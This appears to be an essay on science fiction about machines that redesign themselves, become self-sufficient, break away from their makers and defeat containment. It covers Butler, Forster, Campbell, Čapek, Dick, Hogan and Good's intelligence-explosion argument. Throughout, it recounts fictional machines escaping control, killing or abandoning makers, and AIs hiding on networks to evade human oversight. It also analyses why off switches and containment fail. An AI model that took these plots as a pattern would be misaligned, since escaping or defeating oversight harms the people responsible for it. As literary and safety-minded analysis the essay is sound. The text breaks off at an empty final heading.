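# Science fiction about AI that improves itself, leaves its makers and cannot be contained

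## The story pattern and where it began

Fiction about thinking machines is older than the computer. Nineteenth-century writers imagined machines that breed, improve and outgrow the people who built them, and later novelists, playwrights and magazine authors used the idea in many different plots. In one of these plots, machines become better than people at making machines, find that they can manage alone and leave, and nobody can call them back. "Separation story" is a working label for this plot.

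The full pattern has five steps. First, the machines redesign themselves or their successors, so that each version is better at making the next (self-improvement). Second, they become able to get energy and materials, repair themselves and build more of their kind without people (self-sufficiency). Third, they act together as one agent or one society (a machine collective). Fourth, they break off contact with their makers. Fifth, they defeat their makers' attempts to contain them. None of these steps guarantees the next. A program could repeatedly rewrite itself and still depend on electricity from a power station that people run, and a population of machines could maintain and copy itself indefinitely without becoming more intelligent.

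Few works contain all five steps. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a survey of early machine fiction, summarises S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), which has the first two. Wright's machines no longer rely on people to service them, and they come to design their own offspring. But they take over instead of leaving, and the human race dies out.

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field, not just one such as chess. Containment is any arrangement meant to keep a machine's actions within limits its makers set, such as cutting it off from the outside world, fitting an off switch, or building in values that make it unwilling to do harm. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain what an AI system does. People can lose control of even a fairly stupid system if they have come to depend on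 it, and some of the oldest stories are about this.

Readers often confuse the separation story with three other plots. In a revolt, the machines want humanity gone, as when the factory-made workers of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) kill nearly everyone. In a story of rule, the machine wants obedience, so it has to stay, like the defence computer in the novel *Colossus* (1966), which takes over the world to end war. In a story of caretaking, the machine looks after people until they can no longer do anything for themselves, as in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), where robots under orders to guard people from harm stop them doing anything risky. Imagining that all humans vanished overnight helps to tell the plots apart. The machines of a separation story might carry on as before, whereas the rebels would have what they wanted, the ruler would have no subjects and the caretaker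 would have no work.

Writers sometimes combine the plots. In John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a machine looks after those in its care and then leaves them. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts that the machine sees they have decayed and now treat it as a god, and decides to leave the planet so that they can learn to live without it.

### Butler's letter

The idea that machines might form their own line of descent came out of the argument over Darwin. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, collects some forerunners. Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, marvelled at machines making machines in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). The American botanist Asa Gray, reviewing *On the Origin of Species* in 1860, asked readers to imagine boats that could breed, so that the best designs would spread and the rest would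 go extinct. Gray only wanted an everyday illustration of natural selection, but Samuel Butler took it literally, or pretended to.

Butler (1835–1902) left England for New Zealand in 1859, soon after studying at Cambridge. He set up a sheep run about 90 miles from Christchurch and got hold of Darwin's book shortly after he arrived. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his letter to the editor, "Darwin Among the Machines", under the pseudonym Cellarius.

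Butler argues that machines have advanced enormously from the simple lever to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the time, while animals and plants have changed slowly. The mechanism he proposes is usefulness to people, which plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things, so watches may one day drive clocks to extinction. People also keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expects to serve machines as intellect has served humanity. He concludes that people are making their own successors, and that over the ages people will come to stand in relation to machines as horses and dogs now do to people.

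For a while Butler is quite cheerful about this prospect. The machines would treat people well, since they would need them for fuel, for repairs and above all for building new machines. Butler says this would last only until the machines develop reproductive organs of their own, which he can hardly imagine. But he observes that machinery already helps to make machinery, and that people have every interest in pushing the process further. In terms of the five steps, the machines have a reason to be kind only until they become self-sufficient.

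Butler then changes course and calls for war to the death against every machine. He says that anyone who objects that this is impossible has proved that the servitude has already begun. The argument is clever, but it reaches its conclusion too quickly. If people cannot give up a technology, that shows only that they depend on it, as they also depend on wheat without being its servants.

The telegraph may partly explain why this came from a sheep farmer in a remote British colony. *Thinking Technology*, an essay on Butler and the settler poet William Golder, reports that the writer George Dyson connects Butler's newspaper pieces to New Zealand's first telegraph line, which linked Lyttelton and Christchurch in 1862.

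Butler may also have drawn on the way settlers talked about Māori. Many settlers believed that Māori would die out in the face of European settlement, as they expected native birds and trees to give way to imported ones, and they spoke of this as a law of nature. Te Ara's *European ideas about Māori*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, describes a new era in European racial theory after 1859, when Social Darwinists misread Darwin's theory. A newcomer who heard such talk could easily picture one population displacing another, and Butler's phrase "the inferior race" would fit that picture. The evidence is circumstantial, however. Butler's letter doesn't mention Māori, and its comparisons are with horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, as one would expect from a farmer. *Return Migration and the Mechanical Age* (2007), a journal article on his New Zealand years, makes the safer claim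 that he went home with "a new antipodean perspective on the modern world".

### The Book of the Machines

Butler returned to England in 1864 and kept working on the idea, which grew into the novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a preface to the book, he says he rewrote and enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and based the opening chapters on the Upper Rangitata district of New Zealand. The novel is a satire about a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed its machines. Three of its chapters, available on Project Gutenberg, are presented as a translation of the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so.

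The treatise opens with a thought experiment. An observer who saw the earth when it was a hot, cooling ball would have sworn that consciousness could never arise there, and would have been wrong. So nobody today can rule out a further kind of mind "so foreign to man" that human experience gives no help in picturing it. The fictional author adds, in the chapter printed separately in NZETC's *The Book of the Machines*, that he fears the rate at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine. He wants to destroy the most advanced ones while people still can, although he admits that they are harmless in themselves. This precautionary argument depends on the claim that by the time the danger is visible, it will be too late to act.

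In the treatise, Butler answers the objection that machines cannot breed by comparing them to red clover. Clover needs the humble bee to reproduce, yet nobody concludes that it lacks a reproductive system; the bee is part of that system. People are part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. No steam engine ever built another, but specialised machines make each of its parts, so an engine resembles "a city or society" more than a single animal. *Babbage Meets Darwin* identifies this collective reproduction, in which many unlike machines together produce what none could produce alone, as Butler's alternative to a machine that copies itself whole.

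The treatise argues that competition leaves people little real freedom in deciding what to build, even though they can choose which machines to improve and a bee does not choose which clover to improve. Anyone who refuses to use the best machines loses ground to rivals who do use them, and suffers for it. Machines therefore improve through the competition between their owners, without having to compete themselves.

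Butler applies the same reasoning to the off switch. A critic points out that an engine has no will, while its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. The treatise's author agrees, but replies that the driver only chooses to stop where his employers have told him to. He depends on them for food and warmth, just as the engine depends on someone for coal and water, and either would stop working if its supply were withheld. This reply rests on a strict determinism, in which a man's every act follows from his constitution and circumstances. Even readers who reject that view can see the problem for containment, since a switch works only if somebody is willing to use it, and that person usually has reasons to keep the machine going.

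The author also reckons that without any tools or mechanical knowledge, humanity would die out in six weeks, apart from a few miserable stragglers. He therefore asks for a partial ban that would scrap the inventions of the last three hundred years. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years, after several years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen. Their long civil war is said to have halved the population, and the party that opposed machines invented new weapons to win it.

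The mangle suggests that Butler doesn't mean any of this, and so does the narrator's remark soon afterwards that the Erewhonians readily sacrifice common sense to logic and "cut their throats" over machinery. Butler also gives a reasonable case to a rival Erewhonian, who holds that machines are extra limbs, that a spade lengthens the forearm, and that man is a "machinate mammal". Butler had argued much the same himself in a second piece for the Christchurch paper in 1865. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators still disagree about whether he set out to support Darwin or to criticise him. He seems to have been trying out two incompatible views of machines and enjoying both. Later readers, including the mathematician Alan Turing, took the alarming one more seriously. Turing cited *Erewhon* in 1951 when he predicted that machines would eventually take control.

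The SF Encyclopedia's *Automation* entry credits *Erewhon* with the first treatment of a self-sustaining mechanical life that evolves independently. That is right about the idea, although most of it was already in Butler's 1863 letter. Butler presents the independence as a remote prospect, and in his account people still do the improving. His machines never leave and have no reason to, because they depend on people as clover depends on the bee. They are also successfully contained. When the traveller arrives, the ban has stood for some five hundred years, and the surviving machines sit in museums.

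### Forster and the fear of dependence

Writers after Butler also worried about what would happen to the human body. In a short chapter of 1879, George Eliot imagined machines that could supply, repair and reproduce themselves, alongside humans who had become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous". Butler thought she had copied the idea from him. Thirty years later, E. M. Forster began his story with that decay already complete. He acknowledged Butler's influence, and according to the SF Encyclopedia he was also answering H. G. Wells's optimistic forecasts.

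In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small hexagonal room. People press buttons to get food, music, baths and medical care, and to see their friends' faces on a glowing plate. They find it distasteful to touch one another. A committee has infants examined at birth and orders the killing of those who seem likely to grow strong, because a strong child would be unhappy there. Vashti, who lectures on music from her armchair, is content with this life, but her son Kuno is not, and he climbs out through an old ventilation shaft to see the surface.

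The Mending Apparatus, the Machine's repair system, seals the leak Kuno has made and drags him back down with long white worm-like tubes. Here the equipment contains the people, reversing the usual arrangement. Afterwards Kuno tells his mother that the Machine "develops — but not on our lines" and, repeating Butler's condition, that it would let people die if it could work without them.

Yet Forster explains the loss of control by the way people run the Machine, and very little in the story requires it to want anything. Every year workers know more about their own tasks and less about their neighbours', and nobody alive understands the whole Machine. When the music develops a strange gasping sound, Vashti complains to one committee, which forwards complaints to another that does not accept them from individuals. She then gets used to the noise, as people get used to the mouldy fruit and stinking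 bath water, so they stop noticing each fault just when it might have warned them. At last the beds fail to appear, and the committee in charge of repairs confesses that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, which nobody knows how to do. The communication system fails, then the light and the air, and the population dies in the tunnels.

Forster's Machine fails at the second of the five steps. It can maintain itself for a long time but not indefinitely, and there is no sign that it designs a better successor or has superhuman insight. It does all its damage as ageing infrastructure. Butler's treatise had warned that a sudden loss of steam power would bring anarchy. Forster shows a similar loss caused by neglect, among people who have forgotten that they ever had another way to live.

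Some people still live another way, on the surface, and Kuno has met them. They are the descendants or survivors of those whom the Committee expelled to die in the open air, and they are waiting in the mist and ferns for the underground civilisation to stop. Vashti, dying beside Kuno, is sure that some fool will start the Machine again tomorrow, but he says that will never happen.

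## How fictional machines come to redesign themselves

In Butler's account, people improve the machines, breeding better ones without meaning to. Writers were still using the idea in 1933, when Laurence Manning published "The Call of the Mech-Men". Its robots, who come from another world, are amused that people think they are masters of their technology. The robots see only "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!", a line quoted in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*.

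By then other magazine writers had begun to have the machines do this work, and fiction has since shown them doing it in two ways. In deliberate redesign, a machine plans a better machine and builds it. In selection, machines copy themselves with small differences, the copies compete for something scarce, and the winners leave more copies. The makers only set the conditions. Selection can produce a better machine even if none of the machines understands anything, whereas deliberate redesign needs a machine that understands machines well enough to see what would improve them.

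### Machines that plan their successors

S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* published in 1929, is an early story of deliberate redesign. Wright extended the quickening pace of invention in his own day into a far future where machines design their own offspring. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, he treats their takeover as the next stage of evolution, which only a war terrible enough to wreck the world's machinery could have prevented. To readers who find this incredible, he answers that people in the early twentieth century could no more have imagined what would come of their machines than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have imagined a cathedral dome. This comparison would support any prediction, because the ape could not have foreseen things that never happened either.

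John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) gave a much fuller account three years later. It is set around 2538, when only two million people remain and most spend their time on games and adventure. Thinking machines contentedly do the work. They reason step by step from the facts and always reach the right conclusion eventually, while people sometimes jump straight to it without knowing how. Then invaders arrive from another star with a green ray that kills every living thing but leaves machines unharmed. The machines destroy the first hundred ships, but nearly ten thousand more are a few days away.

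This deadline prompts the machines to redesign themselves. One science-machine studies a captured ship and builds the enemy's force-screen into its own body while the humans are still discussing the problem. Nearly all the machines then spend a day building a new brain, F-1, and filling it with everything the science-machines know. F-1 reads the thoughts of Roal, a human scientist wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton. From this hint it works out how to get energy by annihilating matter, and it builds F-2, a machine half Roal's size that runs on the new power. The effort burns out F-1's generators. F-2 decides they are not worth repairing, because its own type is better, and dissolves F-1 into atoms.

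The invaders still win the battle, and soon Roal and a colleague are the only living things on Earth, sheltering under a screen that F-2 has made for them. Roal talks of a future machine of pure force. F-2 goes outside, builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high and uses it to make a ball of energy about a foot across. F-2 tries to probe the ball's mind but cannot get in. "I can exist quite alone," the ball says, and fires at its maker. F-2 dodges, destroys the ball with the power plant's beam and tries again. By sunrise it has made a golden sphere that is kind and practically omnipotent. The sphere sends the invaders home without killing any of them.

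Campbell recognized that a machine may be unable to check the intentions of a successor cleverer than itself, but he does not resolve the problem or explain what F-2 did differently the second time. F-2 survives the failed first attempt only because it controls something more powerful than what it made, and it would have no such protection from the golden sphere.

In John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), machines redesign themselves because they want to save the people who made them. In his later story "The Machine" (1935), the makers set a thinking machine the task of producing better versions of itself. No machine in either story sets out to become cleverer for its own sake.

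Few of these writers doubted that a machine could design machines, but Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939) is an exception. Robots that have outlived humanity on a ruined Earth try to design and build more of their kind before they corrode, and fail. Their failure seems plausible, since people have brains but can't design one.

### Machines that breed

Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" appeared in the Soviet Union in 1958 and in English in 1968, in *The Molecular Cafe*, an anthology edited by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky. An engineer named Cookling lands on an equatorial island less than two miles across with a fellow military man, Bud, and ten crates. Seven hold only ingots of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days carting the metal around the island, leaving it in heaps, some of one metal and some of all three, and burying part of it. The last crate contains a metal crab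 weighing about ten pounds, with a mirror on its back that turns to face the sun. When Bud demands to know why they are there, Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory.

Cookling is telling the truth, but he leaves out the purpose of the test. The crab can build more crabs from the ingots, and he expects the growing population to fight over the metal until it has bred a superior weapon. A schooner will fetch the men in twenty days. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the arms race goes as planned and ends when a large crab kills Cookling for the valuable metal in his false teeth. Dneprov sets this up in the opening pages, where Cookling laughs and shows a mouthful of false teeth.

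Cookling controls nearly everything about the experiment. He picks the island, the metals, where to put them and the design of the first crab. But he cannot control what his crabs become after many rounds of copying, because that depends on which traits help them survive on the island. He wants crabs that are good weapons, while the crabs that survive are those that are good at getting metal. The same crabs are good at both as long as the only metal within reach lies in heaps or in other crabs. The crab that kills him has not turned against its maker in any interesting sense, and it need not know that he is its maker.

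Selection requires a writer to assume less than deliberate redesign does. Campbell has to persuade readers that F-1 could solve in moments a problem that human scientists had failed to solve for centuries, whereas Dneprov needs only a machine that copies itself imperfectly and a limited supply of metal. Selection is also less flattering to the inventor, who cannot claim to have designed the result. Later writers used it often. The SF Encyclopedia traces the theme of independently evolving machines from Butler through Campbell to Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) and James P. Hogan's *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983). Both novels rely on selection, as does Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008), in which a rich man breeds minds inside a computer.

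Some stories combine the routes. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), people design killer robots for a long war between East and West. The robots become so dangerous that their designers have to leave them to reproduce alone, and the robots then start designing new, more human-looking types.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team, first sketched his argument about deliberate redesign in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Once a machine is good enough, he wrote, people can set it to designing an even better one, and an "explosion" will follow in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this would lead to utopia or the extermination of humanity depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing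 was to give them the aim of serving people.

He returned to the subject in talks in 1962 and 1963, and these grew into the paper that made the idea famous, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes Good only three sentences, which come apart into these steps:

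1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided, as Good adds, that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control.

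The argument works well through the third step, and better than it may seem to. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, provided there is room for improvement. Good's 1959 version requires even less of the machine, which only has to be good enough at designing machines and could be bad at poetry or politics.

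The problem is the fourth step, which moves from "could" to "would". An explosion requires the machine to design a better one, and it may have reasons not to. In the early 1960s Good considered that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. F-1 shows what such a machine might fear, since it wears itself out building a successor that then dissolves it. Each new machine must also be able to design a better one. The second machine is a better designer than the first, but it has a better machine to improve on, which may be harder. Finally, the improvements have to be big and fast enough to count as an "explosion", and Good gives no reason in the passage to think they would be.

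Fiction had already assumed most of these premises. Wright and Campbell both assumed that machines would become able to design machines and would then do so. Campbell also assumed that his machines could keep finding large improvements, at least for a few rounds, and would find them quickly. He also tested Good's proviso that the machine be docile, by having F-2's first ball of energy open fire. Dneprov's story assumes none of the premises, since his crabs get better at surviving but none of them surpasses a human at anything intellectual.

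Good wrote that machines are better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people are better at imagination, which is almost exactly how Campbell divides the work in his 1932 story. But Good's ultraintelligent machine has, by definition, surpassed people in imagination too. Campbell's machines never quite do so while there are people to compare them with. Both of the great advances in his story start from something Roal said or thought, and F-2 acknowledges this when it goes to build what Roal "hinted".

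Good added a way to derive the explosion from a definition, without an invasion or a desert island to set it off. This made the argument easy to repeat outside fiction, and the novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

### How fast the redesigns would come

Whether a chain of redesigns runs away depends partly on how long each one takes. Suppose the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The second takes a year, the third six months and the fourth three months, for running totals of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years. Each redesign uses half the time left before the four-year mark, so the total never passes it. In general, if the first redesign takes a time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, with r less than 1, the whole series fits within T/(1 − r). Here that is 2/(1 − 0.5),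 or four years.

The result changes completely when r is 1 or more:

| Each redesign takes | The first five, in years | Time for ten redesigns |
|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | just under 4 years |
| as long as the last | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| one and a half times as long as the last | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75, 10.125 | about 227 years |

Taken literally, the halving series fits infinitely many redesigns into four years. The thirtieth would take about a tenth of a second, and in that time a machine would have to plan, build and test its successor. Redesign time must reach some minimum long before that. If no redesign can take less than a month, for instance, the first five take as long as the table shows, and after that the machines improve at a finite but still alarming rate of twelve rounds a year.

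Short intervals between redesigns also don't prove that there will be an explosion, because the size of each improvement matters too. If the original machine scores 100 for its ability to design machines, and successive redesigns add 20 points, then 10, then 5 and so on, the same formula limits the total gain to 20/(1 − 0.5), or 40 points. A machine that went through infinitely many redesigns in four years would therefore finish with a score of 140. A machine that started with the same score and took two years for every redesign, but gained 20 per cent each time, would reach about 619 after ten redesigns and continue to improve.

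It is hard to predict whether each round of redesign would bring larger or smaller gains than the last. The easiest improvements usually come first, which would make the gains shrink. But each new machine is also a better designer than its predecessor, so it may find improvements that the predecessor would have missed. The outcome depends on whether the designer's skill grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. No definition of intelligence can settle this engineering question, which has become practical now that companies use AI systems in AI research.

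Because invention was already speeding up in the 1920s, Wright assumes that the intervals shorten. That acceleration is evidence about human inventors in one period, and it doesn't show that machines would sustain it.

The intervals between new machines in "The Last Evolution" don't keep shortening, although readers may remember the story as the purest case of that pattern. F-1 takes a day to build. It then makes F-2 in a single burst of work, and F-2 spends most of a day and a night on its power plant and the two spheres. After that the redesigning stops. F-2, the narrator, is writing some 125,000 years later and reports countless millions of force-beings but no newer type. Campbell's explanation for the size of the gains also accounts for the stop. Memory is molecular in people, atomic in the older machines and electronic in F-2, while the golden sphere keeps its memories in the fabric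 of space. Each great advance comes from moving to a finer material, and nothing is finer than space. The physics is nonsense, but few writers have tried to explain why an intelligence explosion should end.

Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) describes sixty-five machine generations in about a decade, or one every eight weeks on average, but that average doesn't show whether the pace was rising. In Dneprov's story the pace need not rise, because a crab that fights better doesn't necessarily copy itself faster. The supply of metal is also limited, and once it runs out, new crabs can be made only from old ones.

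Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) is a later and much larger treatment of runaway growth. Its nine linked stories, first published between 2001 and 2004, follow three generations of one family. Stross grouped them into parts called "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflection" and "Singularity". Early on, Manfred Macx, who gives away ideas for a living, helps uploaded lobsters find work running a space factory that can copy itself out of comet material. By the time his grandson is grown up, minds far beyond human ability occupy the inner solar system. They trade under a system called Economics 2.0, in which ordinary people cannot compete, and they take the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, a vast computer powered by sunlight.

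Stross, much like Butler, attributes the growth to competition, because anyone who declines to upgrade loses to those who accept. Much of the growth comes from adding more computers, so it doesn't depend entirely on each design being better than the last. This makes shrinking gains less of a problem for the story, but it depends on the assumption that turning more matter into computers keeps producing greater intelligence, not just more minds of the same kind.

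Stross also limits how far these minds can grow and spread. A solar system contains only so much matter, and minds that depend on fast communication would lose a great deal by moving light years apart. When Macx's daughter and her crew travel to another Matrioshka brain, they find that its builders are gone and it has been left to scavengers and to corporations that have become conscious. Stross uses the shortage of bandwidth between stars to explain why the galaxy looks empty from Earth even though it is full of such brains.

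## How the machines stop needing people

A machine that can design a better machine still has to build it, and for that it needs power, materials and somewhere to work. At the start of most stories, people provide all of these. To manage alone, the machines need at least six things:

- energy, from a source they can run themselves;
- raw materials, and the means to dig them up, refine them and move them around;
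- repair, including repair of the repair equipment;
- reproduction, since even well-kept machines eventually wear out;
- the knowledge to build more machines, in a form that machines can use;
- a place that people cannot easily reach.

Machines that lack one of the first five can still last for years on what they already have. Forster's Machine runs until its repair system fails, and the robots of Kelleam's "Rust" keep going until their metal wears out. The sixth matters only while people remain who might interfere.

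### The formula in the safe

Karel Čapek's robots have nearly everything on this list. In *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), the English stage version of his 1920 play, a company on a remote island makes artificial workers of flesh from a substance that behaves like living matter. The factory mixes the ingredients for a thousand robots at a time in a kneading trough, prepares livers and brains in vats, and spins nerves and veins in a mill. Young Rossum, the engineer behind the product, simplified the human body until he had the cheapest possible worker, "the one whose requirements are the smallest". Buyers like this because a robot costs less than a cent an hour to keep. Having such small requirements also means that the robots need very little that they couldn't get for themselves.

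In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, people give robots the jobs that later let them take over. When the play opens, a few human managers live among a hundred thousand robots, who do the building work and keep the accounts. Half a million more grow corn in Argentina, and the company accepts coal as part payment for new orders. The price of a robot has fallen from 10,000 dollars to 150 in fifteen years, and the business manager, Busman, expects every factory that doesn't buy them to go under. Over the next ten years, American workers smash robots, people arm the robots against those workers, and governments turn robots into soldiers. By the time the robots revolt, they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one. They already work as sailors and soldiers, so they can take over ships and armies largely by refusing to obey orders.

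The early robots feel no pain, so they break their fingers in machinery or smash their heads. Dr Gall, who runs the experimental department, sets out to give them pain "for industrial reasons", as an automatic protection against damage. Later he secretly makes a few hundred of them more irritable and more human for Helena, the general manager's wife, who hopes that robots with something like a soul won't hate people. In the first act, when Helena asks a robot typist whether she would let people cut her to pieces, the typist says yes. Ten years later, one of Gall's improved robots, Radius, trembles when Gall threatens him with the stamping mill, where the company destroys faulty robots.

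Gall thinks his changes caused the revolt. Busman blames the number of robots, pointing out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones. Both could be right, since Radius leads the attack and ordinary robots carry it out.

The robots' manifesto orders them to kill all humans, preserve the factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials, and then go back to work. This plan would preserve much of what the robots need to be self-sufficient, but it makes no exception for the people who know how to make robots.

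The managers notice this gap before the robots do. Domin, who runs the company, had planned to sail away with old Rossum's manuscript, the only record of how to make the living material, and expected to dictate terms within a month. But the robots seize his ship and surround the house. Busman then suggests trading the manuscript for safe passage. Without it, he says, there won't be a single robot left in twenty years. Once aboard, the managers could turn the ship's guns on the factory and destroy the secret. Domin refuses to cheat, but the others vote to sell. When he goes to fetch the manuscript, it is gone. Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping to close the factory because children had stopped being born.

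A year after their victory, the robots have dug a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles running day and night. They have no room left for what they make. Eight million of them have died, and the machines meant to make their replacements produce shapeless clods. The robots have spared one man, Alquist, because he works with his hands. They offer him the earth in return for the formula, but he is a builder who never knew it. He tells them to find other human beings, but there are none.

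The robots are close to no longer needing people. To replace eight million dead a year, the factory would need 8,000 batches from the kneading trough, or about 22 a day. The robots have many times the labour, fuel and buildings this would take.

It is hard to believe that making robots could depend on one document. Domin says that a robot remembers everything, so a robot who had spent years at the trough ought to remember what went into it. In a real factory, much of the know-how is also in the workers' habits, and nearly all the workers here were robots. Čapek may not have cared about this. The web introduction *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* reports that he thought critics paid too much attention to the robots. After Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

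The secrecy is easier to accept, because the company has only one factory and guards its process. On the day of the siege, Domin is still planning to open a factory in every country. Each would make robots of a different colour and language, so that robots would hate one another and leave people alone. Each factory would presumably have needed the formula, so people still have something to bargain with only because the company hasn't expanded yet.

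Čapek finally rescues the robots with a miracle. Two of them, Primus and a robot also named Helena, fall in love, and each offers to die in the other's place. Alquist calls them Adam and Eve. The robots would then be able to reproduce, but only because they had become human.

### Factories that nobody can enter

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), a Soviet attack has destroyed most of North America, and the governments on the American side have moved to the Moon with what remains of their industry. Their troops stay behind in cellars and sewers. They are losing until the first "claws" appear, small metal spheres with spinning blades that find people by their warmth. The claws come from former atomic-projectile factories deep underground behind the Soviet lines.

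The claws become independent in small steps. The first ones are so slow that Soviet soldiers shoot them as they crawl out of their tunnels. The best technicians on the Moon improve the designs, and the claws get faster and learn to hide in the ash and slip into bunkers. Then they begin to repair themselves. Automatic machinery stamps out new ones, and people stay away from it because going near is too risky. A claw will attack anyone, whatever his uniform, unless he wears a wristband that gives off a neutralising radiation. Major Hendricks, crossing the ash to meet the Soviet commanders, sees more and more types he doesn't recognise. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the robots eventually design their own offspring. Hendricks recalls no decision to make the claws independent when he thinks back to how they began.

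The claws are useful because they are dangerous, but the danger also drives away the people who might have supervised them. The soldiers dislike the claws and tell each other that the other side would have built them anyway. Butler put much the same argument about competition into his treatise. One gap in the story is that Hendricks never wonders where the factories get their steel, although the army has used claws for almost a year.

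Dick returned to unattended factories in "Autofac", which appeared in *Galaxy* in November 1955. Engineers have built a network of bombproof automatic factories to supply people during a world war. Five years later the factories still decide what to make and deliver it, and the survivors can no longer give them instructions. The survivors want to run their own economy before the network uses up the resources they would need. The SF Encyclopedia presents "Second Variety" as extending this idea to warfare, although it is the earlier story.

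Three men wait for a delivery truck and destroy its load. The truck radios the factory and unloads an identical replacement. The men then pretend to be disgusted by the milk, and the truck gives them a checklist of complaints. None of the categories suits their purpose, so they write in a blank space that the product is "thoroughly pizzled". The phrase means nothing, so the factory sends a roughly human-shaped machine to find out more. The machine can hold a conversation but cannot handle abstract ideas, and the men fail to persuade it that the network should shut down.

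The factories are still following their design, not rebelling, under conditions that their engineers either didn't foresee or didn't allow for. The comic checklist also explains the loss of control, because a customer can use it to complain about the milk but not to refuse all further deliveries. Čapek's robots end up producing just as pointlessly. When they boast of their coal and cloth, Alquist asks who it is all for.

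The men then set neighbouring factories competing for scarce materials, much as Domin had hoped to set robots against robots, and the factories go to war. In the ruins of one factory, the men find a hidden level where machinery is sending out metal seeds, each equipped to grow into a miniature factory. The story ends with a vision of such seeds going into space. Dick said in 1976 that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things, and perhaps arrive at similar solutions. A seed is an efficient solution because it carries the knowledge that Čapek's robots lost and can take it to places people cannot reach.

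| Requirement | *R.U.R.* | "Second Variety" | "Autofac" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and materials | robots run the farms and mines | old munitions factories; source of metal unexplained | factories find their own, while supplies last |
| Repair | little; the company destroys faulty robots | claws repair themselves | factories repair themselves or rebuild elsewhere |
| Reproduction | fails without the formula | automatic machinery stamps out claws | seeds grow into small factories |
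| Knowledge | on paper, then burned | starts with technicians, passes to the machines | in the factories and their seeds |
| A place out of reach | unnecessary once people are dead | underground, guarded by claws | underground, then space |

### The Moon and Titan

Other writers start with where the machines live. In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982) and its three sequels, robots called boppers revolt and build their own society on the Moon. In *Robot Separatists*, a list of stories about machines that leave humanity behind, Anders and Krell note that "air-breathers" can't bother the boppers much there. The machines live on another world in about half of the works on the list.

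The Moon suits machines better than a remote island does. People have to bring air, water and food, but robots need none of these. The lack of air and water also prevents the rust that destroys Kelleam's robots. Clouds never block the sunlight, but each night lasts about two weeks, so the machines would need to store power. Lunar rock contains plenty of iron, aluminium and silicon but very little carbon, which would make plastics hard to produce.

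In Rucker's series, living on the Moon doesn't keep the robots out of conflict with people for long. Some of the robots later try to populate the Earth with robot-human hybrids. People retaliate with "chipmold", a weapon meant to wipe the robots out, but it gives rise to a new kind of creature, part machine and part organism.

James P. Hogan put the machines much farther away in *Code of the Lifemaker* (1983). According to Anders and Krell, a spaceship crashes on Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and its self-replicating machines form their own civilisation. They become free by accident, without having to outwit or defeat anyone, because they descend from equipment whose owners are gone, like the machines in Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible*. Radio signals between Titan and Earth take more than an hour each way, so nobody on Earth can control the machines from moment to moment. Their isolation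 still ends when people arrive by ship and try to exploit them.

Titan would be a difficult home in reality. It gets about a hundredth of the sunlight that Earth does, and its haze blocks some of that. Its crust is mostly water ice, so a population of metal machines would have trouble finding metal. The Moon would be a better place to find metal, but it is much easier for people to visit.

Robert Moore Williams had used a similar accident in "Robots Return" (1938), which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarises. Three robots from a distant planet come to Earth to find out where their ancestors came from, and are surprised to learn that human beings designed them. People leaving a dying Earth had taken robots along, but only the robots survived the mission, and they settled on another world, where they reproduced and evolved without people.

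Machines can also try to become independent without leaving human space. In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* novels, a group of AIs breaks away from human control but keeps running on hidden networks and computers throughout it. This makes them hard to find, but they still depend on the civilisation around them, much as real AI agents depend on computers that companies own.

### Spare parts

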